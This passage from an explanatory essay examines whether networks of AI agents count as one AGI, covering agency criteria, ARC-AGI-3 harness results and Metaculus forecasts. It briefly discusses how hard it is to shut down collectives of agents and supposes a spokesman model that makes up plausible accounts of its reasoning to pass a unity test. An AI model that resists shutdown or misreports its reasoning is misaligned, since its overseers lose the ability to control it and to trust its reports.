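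Manuel Velasquez raises a different objection, which Fourie (2026) summarises in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Velasquez holds that only conscious individuals literally have intentions, while groups have them in an "as-if" sense. This distinguishes an employee from a company, but it distinguishes a model from a network of models only if the model is conscious.

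A team under one operator fits List's account best, if it can settle disagreements and stick to a plan. Fourie describes Peter French's view that a company acts as one because its organisation chart and decision rules combine its members' intentions into a single decision. A harness and a dispatcher can do much the same for a team of agents. A routed product like GPT-5 at its launch is a weaker candidate, because the router picks a model and that model does the rest. An open market doesn't fit the account because its members pursue separate goals, but it could contain group agents such as automated firms. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both firms and markets, so a patchwork AGI might or might not be a group agent.

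### Integration and prediction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as cited in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom thought that such a collective might be loosely or tightly integrated, and that if its integration kept increasing, it might eventually become one unified intellect, though he gave no threshold for when this would happen.

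*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) gives some idea of what tight integration involves. When developers train the modules of one AI together, the modules fit one another closely and may develop their own ways of communicating. The members of a collective need a shared language, which probably carries less information, but they can reorganise themselves more easily. Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

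Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, suggested a blunter test, which is to cut every cable between two groups of computers and see whether both groups still pursue goals. If GPT-5's fast and slow models lost contact, both could still answer questions, so by this test they would be two systems. The members of many teams would also carry on if separated, and so would most traders in a market. But the test can't be quite right, because a single flatworm cut in half can grow into two complete flatworms.

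Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring networks for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information. If integration is what matters, the one AGI in a market might be such a cluster rather than the market itself.

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an agent, however it is wired, if we can predict its behaviour "usefully and voluminously" by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. For List, this kind of predictability is only evidence of agency. A user can predict that ChatGPT will try to answer a question without knowing which model will do it, so the routed product qualifies under Dennett's criterion. Each model also qualifies for an engineer who deals with it separately. A team and its members can both qualify too. A market usually doesn't, since economists predict prices from supply and demand, not from what the market believes.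 Dennett's criterion works well for identifying agents, but it doesn't help much with counting them because it applies at several levels at once.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental approach, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually on the right will turn left once it learns that the cheese is now on the left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

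To find the agents in a system, the experimenter changes how one variable depends on others, lets the system adjust, and records which variables change. An algorithm then identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

The number of agents the algorithm finds depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In an actor-critic system, one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. If the variables include the critic's ratings, the algorithm finds two agents, since the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings. If they don't, it finds one agent that aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

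A routed product could also count as one agent or more than one, depending on how it is described. Suppose its developer trained the router to keep costs down and the models to satisfy users. A detailed description would contain at least two agents, but a description that covered only requests, answers and user satisfaction would contain just one.

The algorithm mistakenly counts agents that share a goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it made this error with a person and a robot that both aimed to satisfy the person's preferences. It would presumably also merge a team of AI agents, perhaps along with their human operator. In an open market, each trader wants its own earnings, so the algorithm should find many agents. But if the experimenter recorded only what the market sells and what buyers pay, the whole market might look like one agent, because its output changes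 when buyers' tastes do.

The unit's boundary also depends on whether we start before or after the system is built. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, and they say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A language model may be able to adapt if its instructions mention the change. If it can't, the causal test would include the developer's training process in the unit.

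### Information that lasts

Krakauer and four colleagues wanted to identify living individuals without assuming that individuals have membranes or reproduce. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define them as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. The simplest of their measures is

$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n) = H(S_{n+1}) - H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n)$$

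Here *S* is the system's state at a given step, and *H* is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. *A*\* is therefore how much knowing the system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next one. Individuality in this sense is a matter of degree, and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants.

On this measure, the weights of a deployed AI model add nothing to the score, because they normally stay fixed and leave no uncertainty to reduce. Conversations, notes and task lists can add to it, because they vary and also persist. In a routed product, the individual would be something like a conversation, and it would survive a switch from one model to another halfway through. A team with shared files would be an individual for as long as the project lasted. Even an open market could score highly, because its prices, balances and reputations carry over while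 agents come and go.

But the measure doesn't show where one individual stops. Suppose two agents that have never been in contact each keep a perfect record of a different coin toss. Each scores 1 bit and the pair scores 2, so the pair seems more of an individual than either agent. Krakauer and colleagues show that enlarging a system never lowers its score, and say that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule: a system has to predict its own future better than any of its parts can, and any addition has to make the prediction worse. The pair of coin-toss records would presumably fail, since it is no more predictable per bit than either record alone.

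In both of these approaches, an observer draws the boundaries. Enactivists, who trace agency to how living things maintain themselves, think a real agent draws its own. Fourie explains that they also require an agent's norms to come from what it needs to survive, and the agent to actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded on these grounds that current language models aren't agents. An automated firm that chose its own members, and closed if it ran out of money, might come closer to being an agent than any of the models it used.

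### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Routed product | Team under one operator | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals and a decision procedure | Doubtful | One, if it can settle disagreements | Many |
| Tight integration | Several | Depends on how closely the members work | Many, perhaps with tighter clusters |
| Predictable as an agent | One, and each model too | One, and each member too | Usually many |
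| Causal test | One or several, depending on the variables | One, perhaps including the operator | Many, or one in a coarse description |
| Information carried forward | One per conversation | One for the length of the project | Possibly one |

The team is the easiest case, since every criterion can count it as one under some conditions. The routed product is surprisingly hard. Almost all of its users would think of it as one thing, because they see one name and one text box, but most of the criteria concern what is behind that interface.

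### A thousand copies

Once a developer has trained a capable model, running many copies of it costs much less than training more models. Ngo expected developers to make many copies of the first AGI and let them share what they learned. Ngo calls the result a collective AGI and distinguishes it from Drexler's network of services because each member is generally intelligent by itself.

A thousand copies of an AGI are one model and a thousand instances, so the number of AGIs depends on which we count, just as a library can have one novel in several copies. Unlike copies of a novel, copies of a model diverge as soon as they have different conversations. An examiner could tell one copy that an invented person is a botanist and then ask another copy what she does. If the copies share a memory, the second can answer. Otherwise, the examiner has tested two systems with the same weights and different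 memories.

Hobson doubted that the line between one AI and several marks a real division, and compared it to the line between planets and icy lumps. Hobson listed nine degrees of similarity between running AIs. The most similar pair is identical bit for bit. An AI and its later state come next, followed by two AIs that share an earlier memory, as happens when someone copies an agent in the middle of a job. Two copies with the same weights but no shared memory come fourth. Below them are models related through training, then separately trained models, and finally models with different architectures.

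Even identical copies can have different goals. *Community First Theory* describes single-celled organisms with the same genome that came to differ through their interactions. Instructions alone can give copies of an AI agent opposing goals from the start, as when one negotiates for the buyer and another for the seller. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using copies of one base model may reduce conflicts of goals within a collective. That seems plausible for goals that come from training, but not for goals that come from their clients.

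Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent agents are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time. A thousand copies can do much more work than one, but their combined advice may be little better than one copy's.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes the lookup-table machine that Legg and Hutter were content to call intelligent. Block imagined that programmers had written down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers,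 but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build the machine. If the judge could choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, the machine would need a stored reply for each of 10³⁰ different conversations. But Block's argument doesn't require anyone to build it, because the view that intelligence is only a capacity for sensible behaviour implies that the machine would be intelligent if it existed.

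A set of specialists partly resembles a lookup table. The dispatcher looks up which specialist to use, and the developer chose the specialists in advance, but a good specialist can answer questions in its field that nobody anticipated. The resemblance is closest when a task crosses fields. Twenty fields make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A network that could handle a problem in contract law and organic chemistry only because its developer had installed a specialist for that exact pair would be using a lookup table with larger entries, unlike a network whose specialists in law and chemistry could work out the problem between them.

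Block's argument is therefore a good reason to test a network on combinations its developer didn't prepare for, but not to require a single model, since a single model could also have memorised its answers.

### Integration, purpose or capability

Some of the criteria suggest that unity is a fact about integration, regardless of why anyone is counting. A human body is one organism because its cells depend on one another, whether or not biologists find it useful to count it as one. List's argument supports this view, since it makes group agency depend on what best explains the group's behaviour. An opponent can object that integration comes in degrees and nobody has found the point at which many things become one. This doesn't refute the view, because baldness comes in degrees too, and some people are definitely bald. The disagreements in the table are a more serious problem. A market with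 lasting reputations but no common goal is integrated in one way and not in another, and someone who holds this view needs a reason to prefer one kind of integration.

Others could say that the answer depends on why one is asking, as it does in company law. A parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, so the subsidiary's creditors usually can't pursue the parent. But under European competition law, regulators can treat the two as a single undertaking and fine the parent for what the subsidiary did. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) discusses an instrumental approach to legal personality, which fits this practice, and a realist theory on which companies acquire interests and identities of their own.

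The realist can object that a purpose only selects the relevant facts. Whether one switch would stop a network, for example, depends on the wiring, not on the regulator's interests. Defenders of the purpose-based view can agree, but they should worry more about opportunism. A developer might count a thousand copies as one system when it has to pay for a licence per system, and as a thousand when it advertises the size of its AI workforce. A regulator would have to set the counting rule before anyone applied for a licence.

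A third possibility is that the question is ill posed and only capability matters. Hobson's doubts suggest this, as does Tomašev and colleagues' description of AGI as a "state of affairs". Ngo gives a good argument for it. Humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans built up a shared culture, not because any one of them was clever enough to take over the world. Knowing whether humanity was one agent would not have helped the chimpanzees much.

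An examiner who measures only capability, and refuses to discuss whether the agents form one system, still has to decide which agents to test together. Some forecasting questions also require a single integrated system, so nobody can resolve them by measuring capability alone.

The purpose-based view seems the most defensible of the three. It allows for any relevant facts about integration, and it explains why the criteria diverge, since Krakauer and colleagues wanted to find organisms, while Kenton and colleagues wanted to analyse the incentives of AI systems. If this view is right, "is it one AGI?" has an answer once someone specifies what kind of thing is being counted and what the answer is for. Until then, it has several equally good answers.

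### When the count matters

One purpose is assigning responsibility. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List calls this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap and thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed it.

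A team of AI agents could cause harm in the same way, if every member did something slightly careless and no human made a serious mistake. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues that moral AI is too much to demand, and that a transfer of liability works only if there is already good reason to hold the group responsible. Either way, someone has to identify the group. That is easy for a team with one operator, but in an open market there may be nobody to accept the liability.

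For shutdown, the natural unit is whatever a single action can stop. A thousand copies of a model on one company's servers count as one, because the company can withdraw them all at once, but copies downloaded by a thousand people count as a thousand. A market is even harder to shut down, because when one supplier disappears, the others have a reason to take over its customers. If someone removed the most capable agent from a patchwork AGI, other agents might replace it within a day.

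Anyone worried about AI systems working against people would want to count goals. Ngo expects a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, because its members may have different goals, but notes that competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Hobson suggests that when one program randomises its actions to stop another from predicting them, this is a sign that the two have separate goals. By that standard, a thousand identical copies bidding against one another are a thousand agents, and ten different models that follow one plan and have nothing to hide from one another may be a single agent.

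## Experiments that keep the model and change what surrounds it

Researchers can measure how much a test result depends on the software around a model, called the harness, by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing the harness and running the test again. In September 2026, a new harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 test from 62.7% to 99.9%. Similar experiments replace a single agent with a team of agents.

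### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but has to work out the rules and the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan that path so that the ghost holds a switch open.

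A level's score is $(h/a)^2$, where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the number a fairly good human player took on a first attempt. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

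Only moves in the game count as actions. Between moves, a system can reason, run programs or consult other agents without losing points. A thousand agents that conferred for an hour before every move would score the same as one agent that made the same moves immediately. The scoring rule therefore doesn't favour a single model over a network, but the harness determines which of them is tested.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

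In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, since the model had completed Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

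OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the private reasoning and, when a conversation grew too long, summarised the earlier part instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI sells the service that provides these two settings, so it had a reason to recommend them. But neither setting contains information about the games, and Sol's weights stayed the same, so the extra 25 points came from letting Sol use what it had already worked out.

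### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games. The standard harness lets a model write notes and keep them throughout a game. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own features, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

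| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

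The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. When both use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The adapter was cheaper at every setting, so Astra didn't do better simply because it had more computing power. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so small differences, such as 98.0% against 98.6%, mean very little.

The bottom row is odd because a model that did no hidden reasoning would have none to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Perhaps compaction produced most of that gain, or perhaps the setting doesn't switch off reasoning completely.

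With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news report on the launch, points out that many people, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. This also counts against TNW's headline, because replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 55 points, whereas giving Astra the adapter added 37. Sol reached only 38.3% when it had much the same two features, though this comparison is rough because Sol's score was on the public games, which ARC Prize has described at different times as easier and as harder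 than the semi-private ones. The 99.9% depends on both the weights and the harness, so there is no separate score for a definition that requires "the model" to pass.

### Is the standard harness a fair test?

ARC Prize wanted a common interface to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. It also worried that people would put their own intelligence into a harness and credit the model with it. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

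*ARC-AGI-3* also reports a less extreme example, in which researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and the foundation tried them on the rest. The "Duke harness" raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so the benefit seems to have carried over to some unseen games and not others. The foundation decided not to use harnesses for official scores, reasoning that a future AGI won't need task-specific help.

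That is a good reason to exclude a harness built for these games, but the Provider Adapter wasn't built for them. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and trains its models to work with them. The foundation had predicted that the most general harness ideas would move inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning had. It also acknowledged that a company's model might be using tools that testers can't see, so "no harness" could mean only that the testers hadn't added one.

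The comparison with people also favours OpenAI. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, and human players don't lose their thoughts after each move. But people do forget things, and deciding what to write down is a skill. Astra was good at it, and invented a compact shorthand for recording objects, rules and plans. The standard harness tests that skill, and the adapter makes it less important.

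ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them separately. The standard harness seems better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they can. The adapter is more relevant to deciding whether such a system exists, because a test that removes reasoning a system normally keeps is measuring a different system.

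### Better memory or more agents

The adapter gives one model a better memory, while other harnesses for the same games add more agents. Fox and colleagues compared some of them on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. They started with an ordinary coding agent and added a log of every move and its result, which the agent could search by writing code. The log raised the score by 15.7 to 21.0 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

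With the log, a single Opus 4.6 agent scored 42.4%. A harness called Arcgentica used the same model to run an orchestrator and four subagents (an explorer, a theorist, a tester and a solver) with a shared memory. It scored 39.0% under the same scoring rules. Arcgentica's developers released only one run per game, so the three-point difference may be chance, but the four subagents evidently weren't needed to reach that score. With GPT-5.5, a harness with two subagents and access to images scored 45.1%, compared with 41.2% for the log, but used 5.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

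Extra parts can also hurt performance. Tufa Labs won the first round of prizes in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for open-source entries, which covered work submitted by the end of June. The team found that its handmade tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and have an arbiter choose among them, but its best run had both features switched off.

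### Teams and single agents at equal compute

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total number of steps, to try to keep teams from winning simply through extra computing. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In one team arrangement, an orchestrator gave out the work. In another, the agents debated as equals. In a third, they worked separately and a final step joined their answers. A fourth combined an orchestrator with discussion among the agents.

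| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used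 up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since single agents succeeded far less often than that on the command-line tasks and teams still gained almost nothing. The newest models they tested were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold holds, stronger models would gain less from teamwork on these tasks, though perhaps not on harder ones.

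The gains in financial analysis fit Tomašev and colleagues' financial-report example. But all the agents in the experiment had the same tools, and a single agent succeeded on about a third of the tasks. The teams did better because they worked in parallel, not because they gained an ability that no member had.

Agents in a team also have to read one another's messages, so a team can use more computing than a single agent that takes the same number of steps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) fixed the number of thinking tokens instead. They compared a single agent with five team designs on questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. With only 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design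 38.0%. At every token limit above the smallest, the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

They explain this with a result from information theory. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything the single agent can read, and *M* is the set of messages that a team produces from *C*, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Summarising a document can't add information about the answer, and it may lose some. A real model doesn't use everything in a long document equally well, however, so a team that filters it carefully can sometimes catch up. The inequality also assumes that the single agent can read everything the team can. In a market where each agent has its own database, the messages could contain information that no single agent had.

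Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine comparisons of teams with single models, including the two above. Many studies compare a team with one answer from a single model, but it is fairer to let that model answer several times and take the most common answer. Teams beat a single answer in 123 cases where the study also reported repeated answers, but in 53 of those cases they did not beat the repeated answers. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that gave repeated answers or had an equal budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so we can't infer from this average how often teams help in general.

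Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three situations in which communication can help: the agents have different information, something outside the team can check their answers, or they run on models that make different mistakes. An open market of agents could provide all three. These comparisons are therefore better evidence against teams of similar agents than against patchwork AGI.

But agents with different information can still fail to share it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the clues that favoured the right one. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The five copies together had the information they needed, but every copy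 mentioned all its private clues in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share them more reliably.

### Composite entries in ARC Prize 2025

Before ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's main test was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Several of the best results came from composite systems. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the competition's winner, NVARC, scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize describes NVARC as an ensemble of a model that keeps training during the test and components based on a tiny network that repeatedly revises its answer.

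Commercial models did better, but at much higher prices. A harness from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Poetiq's solver has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs and corrects the program, and combines several independent attempts. This doesn't show how much the arrangement itself helped, since Gemini 3 Pro alone might also have improved with 38 times the budget.

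A later entry, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), combined models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The models worked with text, images and code to produce up to 29 candidate solutions. Three judges then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and picked the two answers the test allows. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. In Land's own tests on public puzzles, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote would have, because they sometimes recognised a correct answer that most of the candidates had missed.

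Land's system is good evidence that an assembled network can reach a score before any single model does, but its lead was short. By late July 2026, less than six months after Land described the system, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Counting networks would have brought a 70% milestone on this test forward by a few months at most.

### Tasks that nobody chose

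When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was an AGI. It repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%, despite the claims made at the model's launch. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so an AI that masters them may still struggle with open-ended real-world problems. Keeping the semi-private games secret helps prevent developers from preparing for particular games, but it doesn't remove this limitation.

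Many harness results lack even that protection. *Kepler* (2026), which describes another system for ARC-AGI-3, acknowledges that its developers built and evaluated the system on the same public games and hadn't measured whether the harness or the models were responsible for the scores. When someone objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC puzzles, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was for general use. Chollet and colleagues described every harness of this kind they had seen as domain-specific.

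The developer of a network can also choose its members and connections, as well as the tools. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis and 50.3% worse at planning in Minecraft. Someone who saw only the first result would overestimate how general those teams were.

A network could avoid the problem by choosing the right arrangement for each task, which may be to give the whole task to one agent. Kim and colleagues found that a statistical model could predict the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, so a dispatcher might learn to choose this way. But those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest. To test whether a network is general, an examiner would have to fix its members, harness and dispatcher, then let someone who had no part in building it choose the tasks.

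## How the unit changes forecasts and surveys

Forecasters have to define AGI in advance so that someone can later judge whether it has arrived. Some of their questions require a single system and others don't, so two published dates for AGI can differ even if the forecasters expect the same progress.

### The unity clause on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions into one forecast. Its two best-known questions about AGI both opened in 2020. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which asks for a system that can do four things:

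- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, from a former chatbot competition
- match people on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

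The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

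Both questions are short capability checklists with a unity clause, which requires one integrated system to do all the tasks. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a site where people bet with play money, gives the full wording. It requires "a single unified software system", integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. The stated aim is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

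The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a credible statement that it does, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Because a credible statement from the developers can be enough, a company might end up deciding whether its own product is unified.

### A network with a spokesman

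Suppose a company connects four specialist models, one for each task in the harder question, and adds a fifth that answers the judges' questions and can read the other models' logs. Halfway through assembling the car, a judge asks what the robot is holding. The fifth model looks up the latest log entry and answers that it is the left front wheel, with eleven steps to go. This answer reports progress and identifies an object, so the network satisfies the clause's examples of unity.

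Explaining its reasoning is just as easy for the system, and easier to fake. The spokesman can pass on the exam specialist's record of how it reached an answer or, if the specialist recorded only the answer, make up a plausible argument for it. The clause wasn't intended as a test of introspection, so it wouldn't rule this out. A single model's account of its own reasoning may also be wrong.

But the network's four working parts are specialised sub-systems of the kind the clause is meant to exclude. A judge who went by the examples would pass the network, but it seems better to go by the stated aim and fail it, because the examples only illustrate that aim.

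Other networks are harder to exclude. GPT-5's launch version, for example, would probably have counted as unified, since both of its main models were useful for many kinds of problems. The clause seems intended to test for generality, with unity as a rough sign of it.

A system can also be unified but narrow, since a developer could train one set of weights on the four tasks and little else. The rules mostly allow such preparation, although the easier question permits fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. If they banned it, success on four such different tasks would show that a single system could do many others too. A surprise fifth task would reveal the narrowness of both the four specialists and the narrowly trained model.

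### The forecasts since 2020

The early forecasts come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the latest come from Metaculus. The dates in the table are medians.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
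| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when forecasters gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive between September 2026 and November 2029, and a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

According to The Decoder, advances in language models probably explain the big shift between 2022 and 2023. The unity clause may make all the dates later, but nobody seems to have asked the same forecasters the same question without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some forecasters may also be ignoring the question's detailed definition and predicting their own idea of AGI.

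At least one trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

Others have ignored the clause when counting achievements. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tasks in the easier question done: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. The question requires a single system to do all four. The difference probably matters little here, since these are successive models from one company and the last could very likely do what the earlier ones did. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games suggests that the remaining task, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, won't be an obstacle for long, though unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*, those games wait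 for the player to move.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* goes further and treats the question as settled "in spirit" since 2020, by GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Neither system could do the other's tasks, so the post counts two unconnected systems as one achievement, and its date is at least six years before the official one. The choice of unit only partly explains the gap, since GPT-3 also couldn't read images of an exam and Agent57 needed far more than 100 hours of play.

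Matthew Barnett, who wrote the harder Metaculus question, has used a looser unit elsewhere. He and a colleague offered a bet to people who expected rapid progress, and its terms allowed "a model/ensemble of models" to meet the benchmark conditions. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces the bet. The looser unit makes sense there because the bet is about the speed of progress, and how many models produced a score hardly matters for that.

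### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of researchers tend to be less strict about requiring a single system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" rules out human help, but the definition allows a different machine for each task.

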